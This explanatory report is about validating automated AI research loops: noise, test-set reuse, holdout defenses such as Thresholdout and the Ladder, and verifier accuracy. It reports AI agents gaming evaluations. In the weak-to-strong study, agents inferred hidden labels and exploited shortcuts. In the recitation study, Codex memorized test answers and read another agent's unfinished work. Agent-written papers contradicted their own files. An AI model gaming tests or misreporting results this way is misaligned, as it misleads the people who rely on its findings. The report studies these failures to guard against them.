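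Screening works much less well when real gains are small. If the gains in this example were 0.3σ, only 24% of the good ideas would pass the first run, along with 16% of the worthless ones, so the screen would discard good ideas almost as often as worthless ones. Gains tend to be small late in a search. In optimization logs that *Rehearse* (2026) analyzes, the average gain from a successful change fell from 3.6% in the first two iterations to 0.3% from the sixth onwards. The number of runs needed to detect a gain is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a gain one-twelfth the size takes 144 times as many runs.

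The better agents in Prime Intellect's experiment gave borderline results three seeds instead of one and ran the full eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. Weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after one run. In 42 runs, the agent also discovered that repeating a recipe with the same seed still changes the loss slightly, though much less than a new seed does. An agent that knows this can pair its runs by seed to detect smaller differences. Where runs take very little compute, it is practical to repeat them many times even for small gains, and *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports scores from 200 runs of each solution.

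Hu and Tang's experiments are evidence against making every decision stricter. Hu and Tang tested a version of screening and confirmation in which the loop chose a rewrite on half of its questions and kept it only if it also won on the other half. Over 32 pairs of loops with 16 questions, loops using this rule finished 1.6 points below loops that kept any apparent gain (standard error 1.2). A rule based on the estimated quality of the ideas finished 2.1 points below. A conventional significance test did worst on one task, where it lost 7 to 12 points of improvement because it rejected so many good rewrites.

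That version of confirmation had no fresh data. It split the same 16 questions into two groups of eight, which made the first choice noisier, and reused them in every round. The eight fresh runs in the example are in addition to the first test, and they would help little if the agent had to take them from a first test that was already weak.

Accepting doubtful changes during the search can therefore be reasonable, as long as nobody reports the search's own scores as the result. In loops that kept any apparent gain, the final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on held-out questions when the search used 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it used 256. Hu and Tang found that scoring just the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain. This check took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search, and reduced the typical error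 from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still as large as many of the gains, and Hu and Tang estimate that confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

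## When the search wears out its own test

Suppose the new optimizer beats a well-tuned old one by much more than the noise floor, with fresh seeds for both. Fresh seeds change the training runs, but the evaluator still scores every model on the same validation text. A search that has tested several hundred changes on that text may have found one that helps only on that text.

Three kinds of gain can persist across new random seeds without being general progress. First, repeated use of one test set can fit a method to that set's quirks. If a multiple-choice test happens to have slightly more correct answers in position B, a change that makes the model favor B will score better, and the loop will keep it. Second, a method can exploit a shortcut, a pattern in the data that reveals answers without requiring the skill the test should measure. For example, the question writers may have usually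 made the correct answer the longest one. Third, a gain can be real but depend on the setting where the agent found it. A smaller batch, for instance, may help only in a five-minute training run.

| Source of the gain | New examples from the same source | New dataset for the same task | Larger model, tested on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirks of one test set | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
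| Shortcut in the data | Remains | Disappears if the new data lacks the shortcut | Disappears if the new data lacks the shortcut |
| Real gain tied to one setting | Remains | Often remains | May disappear |
| General improvement | Remains | Remains | Remains |

### What each score gives away

A score on held-out data is a fair estimate of performance on new data as long as nobody used the held-out data to choose the model. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) therefore recommends keeping test data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, but a research loop scores every run on that data.

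Testing many models does little harm if someone designed them all before seeing any score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound. If *k* such models answer *n* test questions, there is at least a 95% chance that every score lies within this margin of the model's true accuracy:

margin = √(ln(40*k*) ÷ 2*n*)

With 10,000 questions, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million.

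The bound no longer applies once earlier scores influence the next model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label decided by a coin toss, and used half for training and half as held-out data. A simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into one classifier. It scored over 63% on both the training and held-out data, but 50%, or chance, on fresh data. As in the blood-test example, the held-out labels had leaked into the classifier because they were used in selecting its variables.

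Blum and Hardt show that someone who submits random guesses and combines the better ones can inflate their score by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of hidden labels. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 hidden labels, the combination should score about 61%, while the best single submission would score about 53%.

Dwork and colleagues also bound the risk by counting how much information the analyst has received. Let β be the chance that the test badly misjudges a model chosen in advance. After *b* yes-or-no answers, the analyst could have arrived at any of 2ᵇ different models, so

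chance of a badly wrong score ≤ 2ᵇ × β

For 10,000 questions and an error of 3 points, β is at most about 3 in 100 million. Ten yes-or-no answers from the test raise that limit to 0.003%. After 25 answers, the limit exceeds 100%, so there is no longer any guarantee. An exact score on 10,000 questions can take 10,001 values, so it can reveal as much as about 13 yes-or-no answers, and two exact scores are enough to remove the guarantee. This is a worst case, and most searches will overfit far more slowly.

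### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Both well-known defenses return less information. Dwork and colleagues call theirs Thresholdout. It stands between the analyst and the held-out data, and handles each request like this:

1. Compute the model's score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two are close, return the training score.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, return the held-out score with some random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
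4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. With a threshold of 4 points, it returns 71% for a model that scores 71% in training and 70% on held-out data. If the model scores 80% in training and 70% on held-out data, the program returns something like 70.3%, and the analyst learns that the model has overfitted. Since most answers reveal almost nothing new about the held-out data, Thresholdout can handle a number of requests that grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided few of them overfit.

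On the coin-toss data, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the variables a real link to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. However, an answer can be wrong by as much as the threshold of 4 points, which is larger than the gain from most single changes in a research loop. The experiment also used looser settings than the mathematical guarantee requires.

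Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where participants mainly need to know whether they have beaten their best result. The organizer chooses a step size. If a submission's error rate is lower than the best released figure by more than one step, the Ladder releases the new error rate, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise, it repeats the old figure. With a step of 0.01, six submissions might go like this:

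| Submission | Actual error on the test | Must be below | Figure returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.304 | – | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.297 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.281 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.274 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.262 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The participant never learns that submission 2 was slightly better than submission 1, so can't build on the difference. With this step size, the released figure can improve only about 100 times, regardless of the number of submissions, *k*. The Ladder's worst-case error grows with the cube root of log *k*, compared with √*k* for an ordinary leaderboard. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's error by ten and the limit on the Ladder's error by about 1.3.

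The last row shows the drawback. Submission 6 is 1.2 points better than submission 5, but its author gets the same answer as they would for a bad idea. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a version without a fixed step, which compares the two submissions question by question and requires a gain larger than the standard error of the difference. They applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition site, and the ranking barely changed. That contest had seen little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm.

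The Ladder gives weaker protection when each parallel agent has its own. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Agents that share their findings should therefore share one Ladder. Neither method helps against shortcuts, since a shortcut works equally well on data the agent has never queried.

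### Why people overfitted less than theory allows

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

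That looks like overfitting, but the order of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the scores followed a straight line:

new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

A model that scored 93% on the old images scored about 84.5% on the new ones, and a model that scored 97% on the old images scored about 91.2%, so a gap of 4 points grew to almost 7. If the later models had merely adapted to the old images, their advantage should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover nearly the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest new images.

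Roelofs et al. (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, reached a similar conclusion from 120 Kaggle competitions. Contestants could test their models repeatedly against a public leaderboard, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Roelofs et al. compared the two rankings and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting".

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, October 2026) provides a more direct test. The study trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and chose each model's settings either on validation data or on the test data itself, which textbooks advise against. With 30 random settings to choose from, tuning on the test data raised scores by about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 on a small language task. As long as every model was tuned the same way, the best model on each of the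 five benchmarks stayed the same. When only one model was tuned on the test data, it overtook rivals it should not have in 18 of 40 cases.

Blum and Hardt suggest that people can reuse a test set so often without much harm because researchers who look only for a clear improvement over the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder themselves. An agent, however, reads the exact score after each run and can use every decimal place. It may also submit more often in a week than a research group does in a year, and it can write code for individual test examples. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that their study used random search, which doesn't learn from earlier scores, and that methods that do could overfit more.

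The human evidence also mostly concerns rankings on large tests, while the owner of a research loop needs to know the size of a gain. The loops that rewrote their own instructions overstated their accuracy far more with 16 questions than with 256. The reassuring results therefore apply best to agents that use a large test sparingly, and provide little evidence about agents that see hundreds of exact scores on a small one.

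### Nine agents with unlimited submissions

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which agents could query the test as often as they liked. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, where a strong model has to learn from a weaker model's training labels, many of them wrong, without copying the mistakes. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

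The weak teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and the strong student was one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is what the strong model scores after training on the correct labels. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, recovering 0.23 of the gap would mean a score of 64.6%, and recovering 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

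Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a combined 800 hours. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and they shared findings and code. They could not see the correct labels, but a remote service scored their predictions. Their best method recovered 0.97, at a total cost of about $18,000.

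If the researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents had about seven times as many hours, so the comparison isn't even. The starting directions also mattered, because without them the agents soon converged on similar ideas. Even without those directions, the agents recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

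Some of the agents' methods are easy to understand. One kept the half of the training examples whose weak labels best matched how the strong model groups similar examples, and recovered 0.75. Another trained first on the labels the teacher was most confident about, then on everything, and recovered 0.68.

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with the problem. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the best-scoring model, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions had essentially turned their test set into a validation set. On math and coding tasks, agents found shortcuts, such as giving the most common answer to a math problem, which was usually correct. Some agents used the scoring service to work out a few hidden labels. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such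 entries, but none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix.

Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With a looser limit, the agents chose their submissions more carefully, but the same tricks appeared. This is partly because the best score expected from luck alone rises slowly with the number of attempts, so a moderate limit lowers it only a little. A limit also does little about shortcuts, because an agent can find one by studying the data and confirm it with a single submission.

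The test sets already included data from different sources than the training data, a common safeguard. This failed on math and coding, where methods that exploited shortcuts also did well on the other sources. Wen and colleagues therefore took two of the methods found on the chat task and tried them on math and coding, allowing new settings but no other changes.

| Task | Best method | Second method |
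|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences, where the agents searched | 0.97 | Not reported separately |
| Math | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Coding | 0.47 | Worse than no improvement |

The 0.94 is good evidence that the best method does more than exploit the quirks of the chat test. The 0.47 is still about double the human baseline, but less than half of the original result. The second method's gain was real but depended on the setting, because the method relied on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer on code.

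The last test, run with Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production system, showed an improvement of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical report names a different one, which had recovered 0.78 on the chat task. That method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects it using the strong model's own predictions. In production, those predictions were too weak to correct much, and the team suspects that it asked for them in too simple a way. This single trial is little evidence about the other ideas and no evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

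### One agent memorized and the other held back

Agents can react differently to the same weak test. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa et al., July 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex on a real app that checks whether users have memorized the Quran correctly. The agents had to write a program that takes an error-filled transcript of a recitation, identifies the verses and splits the text by verse. The program also had to reject recordings that weren't recitations. The score adds three error rates, so lower is better, and an empty program scores 2.0.

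Each agent had three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour. In the first study, the loop scored programs on the same 258 recordings the agents worked with, and printed the expected verses after each mistake. Both agents invented much the same algorithm. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, and its code was general and stored no answers. Codex usually continued for longer and drove its error about ten times lower, largely by writing the answers for particular recordings into the program, which the instructions did not forbid. Its final programs each contained 19 to 41 verse numbers.

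For the second study, the team set aside 107 recordings that the agents never saw, told both agents about them, stopped printing the expected verses, and isolated the runs from each other. Codex's programs no longer contained memorized answers.

| Average error over three runs | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, recordings used in the search | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, recordings used in the search | 0.069 | 0.020 |
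| Second study, hidden recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Second study, hidden recordings, verse errors only | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Codex looks worse on the hidden recordings because of a single mistake. Only two of the recordings weren't recitations, so accepting one of those as a recitation added 0.5 to a run's error. On the verses, Codex did better and more consistently. Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected the opposite after the first study. Codex's extra tuning had produced gains that didn't transfer, but its underlying algorithm was good.

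The team made all four changes at once, so the study can't show which of them ended the memorizing. Three runs per agent on one task are also too few to show how either product generally behaves. Isolation mattered in its own right, because the team had to discard an early run in which Codex had read another agent's unfinished solution through shared version history.

The best program replaced the app's hand-built one. Its error on the hidden recordings was 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the old program. The team chose the winner by its score on those recordings, so 0.079 slightly understates its error, though far too little to matter here. The same rare error affects the comparison more, because the old program accepted one of the two non-recitations. Without that component of the score, the old program's error was 0.26, about three times the new program's rather than ten times.

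### Keeping the final test out of the search

A frozen evaluator, which the agent can't change, is the most basic protection. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combines one with other fixed rules in a system that studies how four-legged robots avoid obstacles. The scoring code and test conditions stay the same in every experiment, a reviewing agent checks the code before launch, and the system records a prediction that nobody can edit afterwards. Two versions of the system each rejected about three quarters of their own hypotheses, which suggests that the agents weren't just declaring success. Freezing an evaluator protects the scoring code, but it doesn't limit how often the agent uses the score. In the recitation study, Codex memorized the answers without changing the frozen evaluator.

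The stronger protection is a final test that the agent never queries. In August 2026, He, Wang and colleagues proposed a general version of this rule in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, which is that the signal guiding a search must never certify its findings. They model the rule on fuzz testing, in which a program feeds altered inputs to other software to find bugs. The fuzzer chooses its next input based on how much of the code each earlier input reached, but a separate check, such as whether the software crashed, determines whether it has found a bug.

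In research, the guiding signal could be a validation score or an AI judge's ranking, and the certificate could come from a hidden test, a replication or a laboratory experiment. He and colleagues cite an analysis of MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions for agents. The agents submit the solution with the best validation score. If they had submitted the one with the best hidden test score, their medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher. Part of that gap is luck, because the solution that scores best on the hidden test probably does so partly by chance.

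The proposal is still mostly untested. He and colleagues predict that protected tests will reduce false discoveries, but their experiment examined the guiding signal instead. An agent had to discover the laws of a simulated physical world. In one run, the software repeatedly showed the agent how badly its current theory fitted its data and which conditions it had not yet tried. The agent found the hidden law and got full marks for its explanation. Without these readings, the same agent scored 0.4, below the pass mark of 0.75. The researchers present this single pair of runs as a demonstration.

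A protected test also wears out if its results are fed back into the search. He et al. would return only a general verdict, never a score. By the earlier bound, ten yes-or-no verdicts from a 10,000-question test are harmless, but a few exact scores are not. The test also has to be large enough. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 1.3 points, so one use of the test can't confirm a 1-point gain unless the researcher compares the two methods' answers question by question.

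### New datasets and larger models

A hidden test drawn from the same source has the same shortcuts and blind spots. In one of the simulated worlds, an agent experimented only under mild conditions, where a wrong theory and the right one give the same predictions. The agent named the wrong force, yet its theory matched every hidden test case to within the noise.

This is why Wen and colleagues recommend trying agents' ideas on new datasets, and Anthropic's later study of alignment failures withheld some of its benchmarks for a similar reason. The drop in score is a poor measure of whether a method has transferred, since the ImageNet models lost 11 to 14 points for reasons that had little to do with overfitting. Running the baseline on the new data as well gives a better measure. If the new method falls from 85% to 74% and the baseline from 80% to 69%, the new method has kept its full 5-point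 lead.

New datasets are also limited. Once an agent has seen its result on one and gone back to improve its method, that dataset has become part of the search. Using several datasets during the search reduces this problem, because a quirk or shortcut in one is less likely to help on the others.

Researchers can check whether a gain depends on scale by repeating the test on larger models, as Karpathy did with his 20 changes. These tests take far more computing power, so a laboratory can run only a few. A failure is ambiguous when the method may have needed new settings at the larger size. Researchers also run these tests only on ideas that succeeded on the small model. Wen and colleagues report that approaches based on reinforcement learning, or on learning from examples in the prompt, mostly failed with their small models but might work with more capable ones. A search confined to small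 models would discard such ideas before anyone tried them on larger ones.

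## Who should check, and how much

Most of the checks described so far need little computing, but someone has to run them, read the results and decide what to do next. An agent that finishes 80 experiments overnight produces more code and logs than one person can read the next day, so programs and AI models have to do most of the checking. The agent can check its own work before handing it over, and a verifier (a person, program or AI model) can then check the finished result or report.

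### Four kinds of checker

| Checker | Tends to catch | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Slips, crashed runs, errors by its subagents | Its own misunderstandings, and whatever it leaves out of its report |
| A fixed program | Nearly every case of the fault it tests for | All other faults |
| A separate AI verifier | Mismatches between a report and its code or logs | Faults in files it can't see, and blind spots it shares with the agent |
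| A human expert | A poorly chosen question, a conclusion that doesn't follow | Details buried in thousands of lines of code |

Self-checks find real errors. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed each other's work. Before publishing, 20 of the first laboratory's 62 agents made 32 public corrections to their own claims. But an agent that has misunderstood its task will usually misunderstand the check too, like the agent that reported "41/41" runs complete after counting them against its own faulty list. Self-checks also do little to prevent selective reporting, since the agents that reran training to get better scores already knew what they were doing.

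A fixed program can beat an AI model at a narrow task. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested both on 2,160 simulated customer-service cases for an airline and a shop. In 11 cases, the agent made a database change that the rules forbade. An AI judge approved 10 or 11 of these, depending on what it could read, and a stronger judge still approved six. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether a change was expected with whether one had happened. However, someone has to specify in advance what should happen, which is harder for research than for a refund.

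Checks run by fixed programs can also pass work that is plainly wrong. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports a set of studies that Claude carried out under a researcher's direction. In one of them, a mix-up between two data fields meant that 384 readings examined the wrong program. The automated checks correctly confirmed that the code was identical in every condition, but it was the same wrong program in each. Claude noticed the mistake only when it read some of the material and saw a program return exactly what its tests were supposed to reject.

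### What a verifier has to see

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how well a verifier can detect faults in automated research from a project's paper alone. They studied four faults in projects by two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and assembled 100 projects with each fault and 100 without it. Data leaks and misused metrics were rare, so the team planted them, for example by changing the code so that the training data included the test data, and editing the logs to match. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged each project once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

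| Fault | Paper alone: caught | Paper alone: false alarms | With logs and code: caught | With logs and code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data leaked into training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Results selected by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

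Overall accuracy was 51.4% from the paper alone, about as good as a coin toss, and 74.0% with the logs and code.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist v2 five candidate results and swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The system chose that candidate in 49% of trials, compared with none before the swap. A paper about the chosen candidate would look the same whether or not the system had chosen it fairly, but the logs also contain the other four candidates.

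Even a verifier with 74% accuracy would be hard to use. If 100 of 1,000 projects have a fault, a verifier with these rates catches 78 of them but also flags 270 sound projects, so more than three quarters of its warnings are false. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small model even in 2025, and newer models do much better when they have good records.

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested this with their own research system, which saves every step in an organized history. They took 50 claims from its work on classifying stars, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the altered ones. They scored it by combining precision, the share of flagged claims that really were altered, with recall, the share of altered claims it flagged:

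F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The verifier scored 0.965 with the full history but only 0.268 with just the list of claims. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67.

How the records were organized mattered, as well as whether verifiers had access to them. Verifiers did worse with the records of two other systems, even though those records contained the evidence. In one case, someone had raised a figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six audits caught the change, because the obvious summary file only pointed to another file with the true value. In another, all three audits missed the removal of a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same validation data. Queen and colleagues built the system whose records came out best, but their examples of what the verifiers missed make it plausible that organization explains the difference.

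*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) compared the two kinds of review on complete papers. In its test, ResearchArena, three coding agents wrote 117 computer science papers. An AI reviewer scored each manuscript without seeing any other files. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs, and two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files by hand.

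| Agent | Score from manuscript alone | Score with code and logs | Papers that didn't match their files | Papers with invented or faulty references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

When reviewers saw only the manuscripts, Claude Code's papers scored about as well as human submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference, and half a point above Codex's. The lead over Codex shrank to 0.09 points when the reviewers could see the files. Claude Code's papers were six times as likely as Codex's to contradict their own files, but the manuscript scores did not reflect this.

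The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the reviewers differed in their models and instructions as well as in what they could see. Some of the drop may come from stricter reviewers. The mismatch rates are better evidence, since people established them by comparing papers with files. The manuscript reviewer was also poor at judging human work. It scored accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, while human reviewers had put them 1.52 points apart. According to Zhang and colleagues, even the reviewers with access to the files were too generous to agents' papers. For instance, these reviewers gave credit for honesty about negative results, which human reviewers wouldn't count as a strength.

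Outsiders often can't get the files they need to check a run. Of the 24 systems that *Autonomous Research Agents* examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public seeds or execution traces, which are needed to reproduce a run. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require both logs and code for AI-written papers.

### How good AI verifiers have become

In economics, a University of Zurich project used AI to write 1,000 papers on the effects of public policies from January to April 2026, far more than its researchers could pay experts to review. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) therefore introduced CRED, a classification of research errors with a benchmark that measures how many planted errors a verifier finds. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the planted errors. About 18 months later, by February 2026, the best models found about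 83%, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% recall applies to papers with one planted error each. Recall drops when a paper contains several errors, and even if it stayed constant, a verifier could still miss some. A verifier with an independent 83% chance of finding each error would find all five errors in a paper only 39% of the time (0.83⁵). At 99%, it would find all five 95% of the time.

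The newer model's 99% recall also has no matching figure for precision. An expert judged whether findings were valid only for an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when the researchers chose it. Without a precision figure, a reader can't tell how many of the newer model's warnings are false, and a verifier that flagged everything would have perfect recall. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found the models' confidence scores too poorly calibrated to decide which papers need a human reviewer.

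Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. If someone changes a number in a finished paper, the new number contradicts something else in the paper, whereas a bug in an agent's code can put the same wrong number in the logs, tables and text. Planted errors are also limited to kinds that somebody thought of, and CRED scores verifiers only on errors in its own classification. But many natural errors do leave contradictions. In *Into the Unknown*, the most common fault was a mismatch between a paper and its code, which is much like an error a person would plant.

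The 936-agent study is useful here because its verifiers checked whatever the agents submitted. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model use, or less than four cents each. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The limitation was stated in the corrected drafts, but the agent that edited the journal wrote that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". All 21 text-only judges tested in the study also failed a sanity test in which the words of the text were scrambled.

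Verifiers that used the code did far better. According to Maier, the agent editor once read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answers, for example, and another replaced failed attempts with the correct result. A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had rated major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 rated minor. The referees had often found a real problem, but only running the scripts showed which criticisms mattered.

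Running the code can also reveal faults that reading the results can't. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which describes a system for testing research claims, reports that fresh runs showed one published paper's released code using a different value for a setting than the paper stated. The same work warns that passing the system's tests doesn't certify a claim, since some of them rely only on reported summaries.

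The agents in the 936-agent study were much worse at judging what a correct number means. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof of no effect. Some agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and agents from the same model family missed the same kinds of mistakes, so adding reviewers from that family would not have removed these mistakes.

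### When AI judges disagree

An AI judge can be consistent without being right. In the *Into the Unknown* study, GPT-6 Astra decided which submissions passed the integrity rubric. Alfaqeeh and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them with the same instructions and questions. Astra had passed six of the 30, and Opus passed 12. They disagreed on eight, with Opus passing seven that Astra had failed and failing one that Astra had passed.

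Asking either judge to grade again would not have exposed the problem. When they regraded submissions, Opus gave the same answers at least 98% of the time and Astra at least 93%. Im found an even wider gap on the customer-service cases, where an AI judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's official scoring on only 56.2% of cases. Repeated grading averages out a judge's random variation but doesn't remove its bias.

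Part of the disagreement comes from the pass mark. The two judges agreed on 81% of individual integrity questions, but a submission failed if it failed any one question, so a few differences could change the verdict. The judges also ran in different software, which may have affected their answers. No human graded the same 30 submissions, so it's unclear which judge was more accurate. Both judges ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and those with open weights) in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than either pass rate, although 30 submissions are a small sample.

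A laboratory can use such disagreements by having two different models grade everything and a person review the cases where they differ. Here, the person would have read eight submissions instead of 30. The person would still miss any fault that neither model detected.

### What to leave to people

People are not good at finding errors in unfamiliar code under time pressure. Queen and colleagues gave eight reviewers an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four, who also had the agent's full history and an AI model they could question about it, found an average of 3.5. With four people per group, the size of the difference is very uncertain, and the effects of the history and the AI model can't be separated. Some of the findings that matched no planted error (19 of 33 in the better-equipped group)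 may be real errors the agent made.

One reviewer doubted an error that an AI model had reported and pointed to a figure in the paper, and the model withdrew its claim. An AI verifier can search widely and report specific possible errors with evidence, and a person can judge whether each one is real. This division of labor is sensible because showing that a paper has no errors is very hard, but deciding whether one particular error exists is often easy, since a failed test or a wrong entry in a table settles it.

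Under that arrangement, nobody looks at the results the verifier didn't flag, so people should also check a random sample of those. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a system that keeps a review of research on human–AI collaboration up to date, the developers and an auditing agent both check random samples of 30 papers at each stage. The auditing agent agreed with 90% of screening decisions and 83% of decisions made after reading the full text. It found no wrong figures in the data taken from 30 papers. That result is reassuring but not conclusive, because if 9.5% of all papers had a wrong figure, about 5% of samples of 30 would still contain none (0.905³⁰).

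Experts are hardest to replace when a paper's problems can't be found by checking it against its files. In the shadow evaluations, the graders objected to small tests and sweeping conclusions, which can appear in a paper even when every number matches its log. Expert reviews are slow, so a laboratory has to save them for its most important results.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth running when

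chance of an error × cost of acting on it × chance of catching it > cost of the check

OpenAI has published a similar calculation for its AI code reviewer. It starts with the expected saving from a correct warning, then subtracts the human effort needed to verify the warning and the expected damage from a false alarm. False alarms matter when a check is unreliable. If a check raises a false alarm on a share *f* of sound results, and each takes an amount of effort *A* to clear up, the left side of the rule falls by (1 − *p*) × *f* × *A*, where *p* is the chance of an error.

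Suppose an agent does an exploratory run whose result it won't use after an hour. The result has a 20% chance of being wrong, and acting on the error would waste $5 of computing. Even a perfect check would save only $1 on average (0.2 × $5), so a $10 review by an AI model isn't worth paying for. A program that compares the settings with the log costs five cents to run. If it catches 30% of errors, it saves 30 cents on average, so it is worth running.

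Now suppose that a result has the same 20% chance of being wrong, but several people will spend months building on it, at a cost of $50,000 if it's false. Each check that finds nothing lowers the chance of an error. If the check catches a share *d* of errors, the earlier formula for bugs that survive a sanity test, leaving out false alarms, gives a new chance of

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

The costs and detection rates below are made up. Each rate is the share of the remaining errors that the check catches.

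| Check | Cost | Errors caught | Chance of error beforehand | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs compare settings, logs and reported numbers | $0.05 | 30% | 20% | $3,000 |
| Sanity tests and fresh seeds | $2 | 40% | 15% | $2,980 |
| AI verifier with code and logs | $10 | 60% | 9.5% | $2,850 |
| Human expert, three hours | $300 | 50% | 4.0% | $1,010 |

All four checks are worth running, and together they reduce the chance of an error to about 2%. The earlier checks remove most of the errors before the expert starts, so paying $300 for the expert's three hours is worthwhile only if acting on an error would cost more than about $15,000. False alarms make little difference. If the AI verifier wrongly flagged 30% of sound results and each false alarm cost $100 of someone's time, its expected saving would fall by $27.

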